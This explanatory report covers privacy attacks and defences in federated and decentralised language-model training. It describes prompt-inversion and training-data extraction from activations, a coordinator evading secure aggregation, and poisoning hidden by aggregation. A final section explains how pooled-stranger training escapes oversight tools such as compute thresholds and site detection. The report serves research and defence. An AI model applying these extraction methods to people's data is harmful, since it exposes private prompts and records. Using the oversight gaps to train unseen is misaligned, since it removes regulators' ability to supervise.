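In a property attack, the attacker tries to infer facts about a node's data, such as whether a hospital treats many patients with a certain condition, or a sensitive attribute of the people in the data. *RESFL* (2025) describes an attacker who trains a classifier on features of the updates to guess such an attribute.

For text, extracting the list of tokens used in training, as Shrikanth and colleagues do, already works as a property attack, since the list can reveal the name of a drug or a company. On a 160-million-parameter model, the list contained 866 of the 921 tokens that the nodes had used, missing 6 per cent, and included no others. Used tokens are harder to identify in GPT-2 because it uses the same embedding table for input and output. The list for GPT-2 missed only 3 per cent of them, but about four in five of its entries were wrong.

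### What a pipeline node can read

Activations reveal even more than gradients. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under broad conditions no two texts give a language model the same activations, and they found no duplicates in billions of comparisons on six models. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), recovering the text has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

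An attacker who knows the earlier layers can recover a prompt from its activations one token at a time, because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker tries tokens in the first position until the activations match, then moves on to the next. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 5 million trials. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers the exact text in time proportional to its length.

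Volunteers in systems such as Petals have the knowledge needed to recover prompts from activations, because the model is public. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split a 65-billion-parameter Llama model among four participants. The user held the first part, so the prompt never left their machine. The last participant did its work correctly but kept a copy of the activations. The researchers used these to recover 88.4 per cent of the prompt's tokens, compared with 22.8 per cent for the best earlier method.

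The attack worked almost as well when the user had fine-tuned the model with an adapter that the attacker couldn't see in full, recovering about 85 per cent of the tokens. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reconstructs prompts with a trained classifier instead, and *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) extends the idea to prompts that contain images.

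Training through a pipeline exposes text in the same way. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) had six nodes fine-tune a public model on private data, while the operator of the third node tried to recover the text. The attacker ran public text through their own copy of the model's early layers and trained a second model to turn the activations back into text. This works because fine-tuning barely changes the early layers. With GPT2-XL, the attacker recovered 62 per cent of the private email addresses exactly.

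Pre-training is harder to attack, as it is with backdoors, because contributors have no matching copy of the model to practise on. The risk is greater for an organisation that fine-tunes a public model on its own records using strangers' machines, since anyone can download the starting weights.

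## What protects private data, and what does the protection cost?

Privacy attacks on updates work best when the attacker can read one node's update by itself. Secure aggregation hides each update inside a sum, while differential privacy limits how much the result can depend on any one person's data. Because they protect against different things, a federation that needs both protections has to take on the overhead of both methods.

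### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the protocol that many later ones build on. Every pair of nodes agrees on a random number, the mask. One node adds the mask to its private value and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose three nodes hold the values 3, 5 and 8. Nodes 1 and 2 agree on the mask 10, nodes 1 and 3 on 4, and nodes 2 and 3 on 7.

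| Node | Private value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +10 + 4 | 17 |
| 2 | 5 | −10 + 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | −4 − 7 | −3 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The coordinator adds the messages 17, 2 and −3 and gets 16, the true sum of the private values. It cannot recover the individual values, because 1, 6 and 9 with different masks would produce the same three messages.

Real updates need one mask per parameter. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so the size of a masked value reveals nothing about the original. With a limit of 100, node 3 would send 97 instead of −3, and the total of 116 would wrap around to 16. Two nodes agree on a short secret seed, and each expands it into the same long list of random numbers, so they don't have to send each other masks as long as the model.

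If node 3 goes offline before sending, its partners' masks don't cancel. The coordinator gets 17 + 2 = 19 instead of 8, because nobody subtracted the masks 4 and 7. To prevent this, every node splits the key that generates its masks into shares before sending anything, and gives one share to each of the other nodes. Any *t* shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than *t* reveal nothing about it. If at least *t* of those nodes stay online, the coordinator can rebuild node 3's masks and subtract the missing 11.

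This repair can expose the private value of a node that was only slow. Suppose node 3's −3 arrives after the coordinator has rebuilt its masks. Adding 11 then gives 8, node 3's private value. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each node add a further mask of its own, which it also splits into shares. Honest nodes help the coordinator remove a node's pairwise masks if that node dropped out, or its own mask if its update arrived, but never both. If node 3's own mask were 20, its late message would be 17, and adding 11 would give 28 instead of 8.

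The threshold *t* also determines how much collusion the protocol can withstand. If *t* is more than two-thirds of the nodes, then even when just under a third of them collude with the coordinator, the sum it receives still covers at least a third of the nodes. If the coordinator itself might cheat, the nodes also need a trusted registry of each other's keys, because otherwise the coordinator could invent all the other participants.

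### What secure aggregation costs

Masked values take more bits because they must have room for the sum across all nodes. With 1,024 nodes and 16-bit values, each masked number needs 26 bits. Keys and secret shares add a fixed amount of data per partner, so they make up a smaller fraction of the traffic as the model grows.

| Nodes | Parameters | Traffic relative to unprotected updates |
|---|---|---|
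| 1,024 | 1 million | 1.73 |
| 16,384 | 1 million | 3.62 |
| 16,384 | 17 million | 1.98 |

By the same formula, five hospitals training an 8-billion-parameter model would send only 19 per cent more data than without protection.

Dropouts slow the coordinator down because it must regenerate the masks between every missing node and every survivor. In Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype, with 1,000 nodes holding 100,000 values each, the coordinator took 5 seconds when no nodes dropped out, 3 minutes when 10 per cent did, and 7 minutes when 30 per cent did. The prototype used a single processor thread, so a real system could be much faster, but Gboard's early model had 14 times as many values.

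*Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) notes that the number of key exchanges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Later protocols need fewer exchanges because they pair each node with only a few neighbours. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses this approach for hospitals' recordings of brain activity.

*DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) uses a small committee of nodes instead of masks to sum the updates. Each node splits its update into shares and sends one to each committee member. The members add up the shares they receive, and the coordinator combines these partial sums into the total. In simulations with 100,000 nodes and 100,000 values per update, this was 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier protocol.

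That speed depends on large downloads by the committee members, which may be phones. With a million nodes and a million parameters, the fastest settings would make each member download 12 gigabytes per round, which would take ten minutes at the assumed 20 megabytes per second. Other settings cut this to 269 megabytes and are still three times as fast as the rival protocol. A million parameters is tiny compared with a language model, but about the size of a small adapter.

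Pairwise masking also conflicts with the sparse updates that save so much bandwidth in open runs. Each node sends only its largest values, so the positions differ from node to node. A mask cancels only if both partners send a number for the same position, so nodes that use masks must either send every position or agree in advance which ones to send.

### What the sum still reveals

*Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) treats the sum as the gradient of one large batch. An attacker who can reconstruct records from such a batch can still do so, but cannot tell which node they came from. If a record contains the patient's name, it still identifies the patient. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack on text also needs only the average.

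Larger groups protect private data better. Ezzeldin (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, derived an upper limit on leakage that is inversely proportional to the number of nodes when each node sends a single gradient. In experiments, leakage grew with the number of rounds, so the risk is greater in a long training run among a few hospitals.

A malicious coordinator can defeat secure aggregation by sending different models to different nodes. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that this works however many nodes take part. If every node except the victim gets a model whose gradients are zero for certain parameters, the sum for those parameters is the victim's update, even though the masks work correctly.

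Nodes can detect a coordinator that sends them different models by comparing fingerprints of the models they receive. But Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that some attacks send the same doctored model to everyone. Their protocol reveals the total for a parameter only if at least *t* nodes sent a non-zero value for it. To count these nodes, the coordinator and some helper nodes learn which positions each node changed. Suimon and colleagues think this poses little threat, which is probably right for image models. In a language model, the changed positions in the input embedding table can reveal a node's words, so the protocol could leak them if it covered that table.

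### What differential privacy promises

Secure aggregation says nothing about what the finished model gives away. Differential privacy does, by requiring that the result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ in one record, and let *M* be the whole training procedure, including its random choices. For every set *S* of possible results,

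$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Epsilon (*ε*), the privacy budget, limits how much more likely one record can make any result. Delta (*δ*) is roughly the chance that this limit fails, so it should be tiny. If *δ* is negligible, seeing the model multiplies an attacker's odds that a particular record was in the data by at most *e* to the power of *ε*.

| *ε* | Odds rise at most | Attacker who was 50% sure becomes at most | Attacker who was 1% sure becomes at most |
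|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 73% sure | 2.7% sure |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 88% sure | 6.9% sure |
| 8 | 2,981-fold | 99.97% sure | 97% sure |

At an *ε* of 8 the formal promise is weak, although practical attacks usually learn far less than the limit allows.

### Clipping and adding noise

The usual way to train with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which changes each training step as follows.

1. Compute a separate gradient *gᵢ* for each example in the batch.
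2. Clip it, which means shortening any gradient that is longer than a limit *C*.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise proportional to *C*.
4. Divide by the batch size *B* and update the model as usual.

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The noise multiplier *σ* sets the noise level. Suppose *C* is 1 and two examples have the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). Their lengths are 5 and 0.5, so the first shrinks to (0.6, 0.8) and the second stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.4), the noisy sum is (0.4, 1.6), and the step uses the average, (0.2, 0.8).

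Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed at all. Clipping without noise is a poor defence. *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2025) reports that gradient inversion attacks often get past it because the attacker can estimate the clipping limit from the lengths of the gradients received.

Large models need very large batches for the noise to average out. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters that is private from the first training step. It used a noise multiplier of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. Across all the parameters, the noise in each step was about 4 per cent as long as the longest possible average gradient. With a batch of 32, it would have been 600 times as long. Training used about 53 trillion tokens, 3.5 times as many as for Llama 3 70B, which is 70 times as large.

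Ren and Zhang show that with a fixed learning rate, the privacy noise keeps pushing the parameters around, so their guarantee leaves a gap to the best possible loss however long training runs. In their formula, the gap grows with the square of the noise multiplier and the square of the clipping limit.

### One record, or one person?

A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee has an *ε* of 2 and covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a person's phone number appears in five sequences, the simplest bound for that person rises to an *ε* of 10, which means weaker protection.

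Google found no memorised text when it tested VaultGemma on about a million randomly chosen training samples. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them word for word, compared with 10.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B. Both results are consistent with VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee, which protects rare text much better than repeated text.

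Phones call for protection of the whole person, or at least the whole device. The phone clips its entire update, and the noise must hide everything its owner typed. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained more than 20 Gboard language models with device-level guarantees, though only two of them also used secure aggregation. It stated the guarantees in a related measure, *ρ*, with values between 0.2 and 2. The standard conversion is

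$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

which gives an *ε* of about 4.5 to 16 at a *δ* of 10⁻¹⁰. These are loose limits, but they cover everything a phone contributed, so VaultGemma's lower figure for a single sequence is not a stronger promise to a person. Hospitals usually protect individual records or patients. With only five hospitals, noise strong enough to hide a whole hospital's contribution would drown out the average.

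### Who adds the noise?

If the coordinator adds the noise after summing the updates, the devices have to trust it with the unprotected sum, and also with each update unless they use secure aggregation. If each device adds enough noise to protect itself, the devices don't have to trust the coordinator, but the total noise grows with the square root of the number of devices. Secure aggregation allows a compromise where each device adds a small part of the noise and the masks hide its lightly protected update. The table compares the three for 10,000 devices.

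| Who adds noise | Noise on one device's update | Noise in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | None | *σC* |
| Each device, enough to protect itself | *σC* | 100 *σC* |
| Each device, a small part, with masks | 0.01 *σC* | *σC* |

The compromise depends on the devices adding their noise. If half of them don't, the noise in the sum falls by 29 per cent and the privacy guarantee weakens for everyone.

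### What the noise does to language models

VaultGemma shows how much quality a model can lose when its whole training is private.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the next sentence (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

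Google Research's *VaultGemma* compares the model with non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison is about right for science questions but too favourable for HellaSwag, where the model scores 9 points below GPT-2.

Fine-tuning a public model loses less accuracy, because the model has already learned general language without noise. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of two models at sorting news by topic and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

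| Model and task | Not private | *ε* = 8 | *ε* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, news topics | 90.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sentence pairs | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, news topics | 92.6% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentence pairs | 87.2% | 79.6% | 78.9% |

Most of the loss comes from making training private at all. Tightening *ε* from 8 to 3 lowers scores by at most about 2 more points, so a developer who has accepted the loss at 8 may as well take the stronger guarantee. The starting model matters far more. On sentence pairs, where guessing would score about 33 per cent, Llama lost 31 points and Gemma lost less than 8.

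Ordinary scores such as perplexity can also fail to show a loss of factual accuracy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles newer than its training data. They asked it to write articles on the same topics and measured the share of claims that the originals supported. For articles about AI, the share was 37.7 per cent without differential privacy, 33.8 at an *ε* of 16 and 31.6 at 8. The model scored 32.9 before fine-tuning, so at an *ε* of 8 it had apparently learned no new facts about AI. On science articles, the private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one but made more false claims.

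In a separate test, Ramesh and colleagues taught the small model GPT-2 invented facts. At an *ε* of 13 or below, it failed to learn even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The test used only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds mean little. Some of this failure is intended, since a private model should not remember a fact from a single patient's file. More worryingly, the models filled the gaps with false statements, which in a hospital could be worse than giving no answer.

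### Sealed processors

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. It can also prove which program it is running, a process called attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key certified through the manufacturer. A phone can compare that fingerprint with one for published source code and, if they match, send an update that only this program can decrypt. The program averages the updates, adds noise if required and releases only the result. Nodes need no pairwise masks, can drop out without disrupting the averaging, and can send sparse updates.

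In March 2025 Google described a system of this kind that finds words missing from Gboard's vocabulary. It counts words rather than training a model, but the same design suits federated learning. Meta's training system for phones uses sealed hardware for less of the work. The sealed program handles only the short seeds needed to remove the masks, so the larger updates do not have to enter it.

In benchmarks, running a language model on a single H100 in Nvidia's confidential mode has mostly slowed text generation by less than 10 per cent, largely because the data that moves between the chip and the main processor has to be encrypted. Training across many chips moves much more data, so it could slow down more.

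Attackers have repeatedly broken the seal. The Foreshadow attack of 2018 extracted Intel's signing keys using only software, and Intel had to issue fixes. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's memory and its circuit board. They recovered signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and attacked AMD's equivalent. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass as a sealed one. Intel and AMD do not count physical tampering among the attacks their products must resist. In federated learning, however, the server may belong to the coordinator, the party the nodes want to hide their data from. Renting the machines from an independent cloud provider makes tampering harder but adds another company to trust.

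### Why homomorphic encryption is still too slow

Homomorphic encryption lets the coordinator add up encrypted updates without decrypting them, while the nodes keep the key. Paillier, a common scheme, turns each number into 4,096 bits at a standard key length, so an 8-billion-parameter update would grow from 16 gigabytes to 4 terabytes. Packing many values into one encrypted number removes most of that growth, but the nodes must still encrypt and decrypt every value. Training the model on encrypted data would be at least thousands of times slower. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, describe the computation and communication required as prohibitive, especially for large networks. Encrypting updates to small adapters is more realistic, but the decrypted sum still reveals as much as secure aggregation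 does.

### Hidden updates can hide poison

If the node with the value 5 sends 5,000 instead, the coordinator sees a total of 5,011 and can tell that something is wrong, but not which node caused it. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest rerunning the round with other nodes when the total is obviously wrong, but concede that an attacker who only doubles its values may go unnoticed. Krum, the median and Gauntlet's scores can't be used here because they all require individual updates. Differential privacy doesn't solve the problem either, because each device clips its own update, and a dishonest one can skip this step without the coordinator noticing.

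One remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a node prove a statement about its hidden update, such as that its length is under a limit, without revealing anything else. In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that even one proof that a node's values were in range would use more resources than their entire protocol. More efficient methods have appeared since, and *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) cites several schemes that combine secure aggregation with resistance to poisoning, including one based on such proofs. The work still grows with the number of parameters, and a size limit does not stop a small, carefully aimed backdoor.

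Several independent servers can share the checking instead. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers each hold only part of every update, and together they verify the updates and add noise. They then compare fingerprints of the new model, so a single dishonest server cannot change it unnoticed. Any two servers could probably read the updates if they colluded, so the federation needs three operators who will not collude.

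Trusted hardware is more flexible, because the sealed program can read every update and run any test on it. But its security depends on the manufacturer and on whoever has physical access to the machine. An attacker who breaks the seal can read every update, whereas masks protect the nodes even from an operator who controls the server.

The coordinator can also divide the nodes into groups, use secure aggregation within each group and apply a robust rule to the group sums. *SAFELearning* (2021) forms the groups at random and hides the grouping from the nodes, so attackers can't arrange to work together. *CQSA* (2026) also aggregates by clusters, in a design that relies on quantum communication. The difficulty is choosing the group size, as a simple calculation shows. If a share *α* of the nodes is malicious, a random group of *m* nodes contains no attacker with probability

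$$(1-\alpha)^m$$

and the median of the group sums is reliable only while most groups are clean.

| Group size | Groups with an attacker if 5% of nodes are malicious | Share of malicious nodes that taints half the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 21% |
| 5 | 23% | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 3.4% |

Small groups resist poisoning better but hide each update among fewer others. The limit on leakage is 20 times as high for a group of 5 as for a sum over 100 nodes, according to Ezzeldin's result. Rejecting a poisoned group also discards the updates from its honest members.

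Groups hardly help a federation of five hospitals. If two hospitals form a group, a coordinator that colludes with one of them can subtract that hospital's update from the sum to get the other's. Because the hospitals are named institutions, they can instead sign contracts and audit one another's software, which probably does more to prevent poisoning than any of these protocols.

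## How far has decentralised training come, and what does it mean for oversight?

Federations of phones and hospitals have mostly trained small models or adapters. Start-ups that pool machines over the internet have pre-trained language models with tens of billions of parameters. Their main runs are Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, Nous Research's Consilience and Covenant AI's Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos's Orion-100B had more parameters, but the company stopped training it after about 1/700 of the computation used for Covenant-72B.

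### The main runs in numbers

*Covenant-72B* compares these models with two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and with K2, from the open-source project LLM360, all three trained in ordinary data centres. In the table, compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, and the scores are for general knowledge (MMLU), choosing the next sentence (HellaSwag) and harder school science (ARC-Challenge).

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
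|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
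| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

Prime Intellect and Nous Research chose who could take part, while anyone could join Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100 chips, while Covenant-72B used about 160 of the newer B200s across up to 20 nodes.

Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that used a similar amount of compute, and concludes that decentralising training reduces quality only modestly. Consilience fits that conclusion less well. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among the four options, and scored lower than LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests in the comparison despite using 3.4 times as much compute. Its training data may explain part of this, because Nous Research mixed English web text with code and text in other languages, which the tests hardly cover. Covenant AI also tested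 a version from the first run, and Nous Research was still working on the model.

### A match with a 2023 model

Covenant-72B scored 1.5 points above LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU and 1.3 points above it on easier science questions, but 0.6 to 5.4 points below it on the other five tests. It used 57 per cent as much compute, which is an achievement for a model trained on machines that strangers supplied over the internet.

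But Covenant AI announced its model in March 2026 and could use what developers had learned since Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023. The model copies the layer design of Llama 3 and learned mostly from DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text that LLaMA-2's developers did not have. A data-centre run with the same data and compute might well have beaten LLaMA-2 too. Nobody has trained that control model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of decentralising from the effect of a better recipe.

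Clark writes in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter about AI research, that people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but would find it old-fashioned in 2026. Covenant AI's chat version of the model solved 26 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. That is well above the 11 per cent that LLaMA-2's chat version solved, but still low.

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024 and about the same size as Covenant-72B, used 13 times as much compute. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,050 times as much as Covenant-72B. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, the gap is now closer to 10,000 times.

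### Runs on ordinary machines

Training runs that allow ordinary graphics cards are much smaller. Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues' public run, used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, one-eighteenth of Covenant-72B's total.

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency, TAO. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes a later run on the same network. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves linked 128 strangers' machines to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Starting the run took five minutes and cost about 5 TAO (some $1,500 at the April 2026 price). The article's claim that the same set-up would work for a model with 100 billion parameters is untested.

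The smallest project, CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, had barely begun in December 2026. Volunteers' machines are meant to download the model and train it together, but its roughly 657 million parameters were all still random numbers. The page describing the model also gives a figure of 502 million, which is probably left over from an earlier design. The listed layers and vocabulary work out to 657 million parameters, while the lower figure fits the same layers with GPT-2's smaller vocabulary.

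Training Crowd-v1 takes 10.5 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, which just fits on a 12-gigabyte gaming card. The model is also close to the 600 million parameters that home connections can synchronise in ten minutes without compression. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One card running at 10 trillion FLOP per second could do that in two months, so using many machines saves time but isn't essential for a model this size.

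### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute of decentralised projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while the largest runs of any kind grew about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the time needed to close a gap *G* would be

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln(20/5)}$$

At current growth rates, decentralised training would take five years to close a 1,000-fold gap in training compute with the frontier. Epoch AI estimated five and a half years, which fits the roughly 1,700-fold gap between Consilience and Grok 4.

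Epoch AI did not expect bandwidth to stop this growth. It estimated that INTELLECT-1's network links could have supported a model eight times as large if the nodes had rounded updates to 4 bits and sent only a quarter of the values. Larger models should also be trained on proportionally more text, so training compute could rise 64-fold. Finding enough chips is harder. Many are outside the leading companies, as Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But a decentralised network still has to persuade the owners to lend or rent out their chips.

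Two earlier networks suggest how large decentralised training could become. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate the movements of proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3. The machines that maintain Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, enough to buy a one-gigawatt AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

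Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is a close comparison for decentralised AI training. Kryś and colleagues point out that AI training is a very different workload from Folding@home's, so the network's raw speed does not translate directly into training speed. Bitcoin's miners bought their hardware because mining paid. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in the main decentralised AI start-ups by mid-2025, a 200th of the value of Bitcoin's machines.

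Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their size, that this left room for three to six more years of rapid growth, and that they would still not catch up with the largest runs this decade. Three to six years seems too long, because at 20-fold growth a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three. The conclusion about catching up still holds. Starting from Covenant-72B, decentralised runs growing 20-fold a year would reach the Bitcoin-sized limit in early 2029. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would by then be roughly 50 times bigger than that limit.

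### What happened in 2026

Growth in the compute used for decentralised training slowed sharply. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had finished 16 months earlier. That is growth of about 4.7 times a year, the same pace as the frontier, so the gap stopped closing. If the earlier average of 20 times a year had continued, it would have produced an open run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026, and no run with published figures appears to have come near that. The earlier average was probably high largely because the runs in the first few years were tiny.

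Covenant-72B supports Epoch AI's view that chips are scarcer than bandwidth. The model was 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1, close to the eightfold increase that Epoch AI thought compression would allow, but it was trained on only 10 per cent more tokens. Covenant AI had to lengthen the training schedule by 13,500 steps, about a week, because fewer nodes took part than planned.

The network was also slower than Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI put its effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 1/300 of the speed Microsoft's Atlanta site could reach. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. But 20 nodes that each process about 12 million tokens in a 21-minute round achieve only about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. With the average number of nodes, the run would have taken 80 days without a pause. Epoch AI's figure is close to the combined rated 8-bit speed of all the participating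 chips, which probably explains the difference. Using the lower figure, the Atlanta site was nearly 4,000 times as fast as the network.

### Who controlled Covenant-72B?

On average, 24.4 nodes took part in each round and the scoring system used updates from 16.9 of them, so about three in ten submissions had no effect on the model. At least 70 registered identities contributed over the run. *Covenant-72B* treats this as a minimum because identities can change hands, but one operator can also hold several, so the number of people may have been lower.

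Cruz objects that almost nobody can afford a $50-an-hour node. This fairly describes who took part, since running one for 80 days would have cost about $96,000. It is a weaker criticism of the design, because participants earned TAO for useful work, and someone with enough money could join without a reputation or Covenant AI's approval.

Several parts of the run were still centralised. Nodes exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage. A validator chose whose work counted. Covenant AI wrote the software, set the learning rates and changed them during training when progress stalled.

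The sharpest dispute was over Bittensor, the network Covenant AI used to train the model. Covenant left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after announcing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports accusations against Steeves by Covenant's founder, Sam Dare. Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled the three people who formally approve changes to Bittensor, and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of stopping payments to Covenant's subnets (the separate projects Bittensor hosts), removing the team's powers to moderate its own community channels, and timing large sales of tokens to put pressure on the company.

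Steeves did not answer these charges directly. He wrote that the episode would lead to subnets that run without a leader. He also announced a rule tying ownership of a subnet to how long its team commits its tokens, so that investors could see if an owner was preparing to leave. Others blamed Covenant AI for leaving without warning its backers. TAO fell 15 per cent in two hours. A partner at a Bittensor investment fund said that the network was much bigger than one project.

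Later events partly support both sides. Covenant AI had published its weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so nobody could take the model back. The subnet also carried on without the company. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the subnet's ambitions two weeks after the split. By August the subnet had produced Teutonic-I, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Its technical report credits four people, with Steeves listed first. That fits Dare's claim that Steeves never gave up control, though a founder might also step in only because the previous team had left.

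### A contest instead of a shared run

Teutonic-I was produced through a contest, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Participants downloaded the current best model, trained it further independently using any method, and submitted the result. The organisers ran both models on the same passages of text, chosen by a fixed rule. The challenger replaced the best model only if its average error was lower by a set margin, in a test that allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Over 70 days, challengers won 203 of 2,163 comparisons.

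Participants never exchanged gradients, so slow links hardly mattered. The drawback is that more than nine in ten attempts contributed nothing. Teutonic-I also had to fit on each participant's own hardware, which favours small models.

It has an eighth of Covenant-72B's parameters but scored higher on MMLU (75.3 against 67.1) and on average over 11 tests (62.3 against 57.6). The organisers judged the models on 12 unnamed data sets, and nobody has reported checking these for test questions. Training on leaked questions would have helped a participant win only if those data sets contained them, which remains possible. The total compute is also unknown because participants did not have to report their hardware or data.

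### Which rules depend on a few large sites?

Several ways of overseeing AI assume that advanced training needs a very large data centre, that governments can find it, and that its owner will be accountable for what happens there. How well these methods work when training is decentralised depends on who is distributing it.

| Rule or tool | A company links its own sites | Strangers pool their machines |
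|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Still work | Work only if someone adds up the total |
| Spotting large sites | Still works | Fails |
| An organiser who can stop the run | Still works | Has worked so far |
| Export controls on chips | Still work | Still limit the size of a run |

A compute threshold applies extra duties to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B used a 21st of that. If the compute used in open runs keeps growing 4.7-fold a year, one would exceed the threshold in early 2028. A run the size of Folding@home would far exceed it.

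Covenant AI published the numbers of parameters and tokens for Covenant-72B, so anyone can work out its training compute, but this isn't possible for Teutonic-I. A regulator assessing Teutonic-I would also have to decide whether to include the compute used in losing attempts, and which of the winners is the developer.

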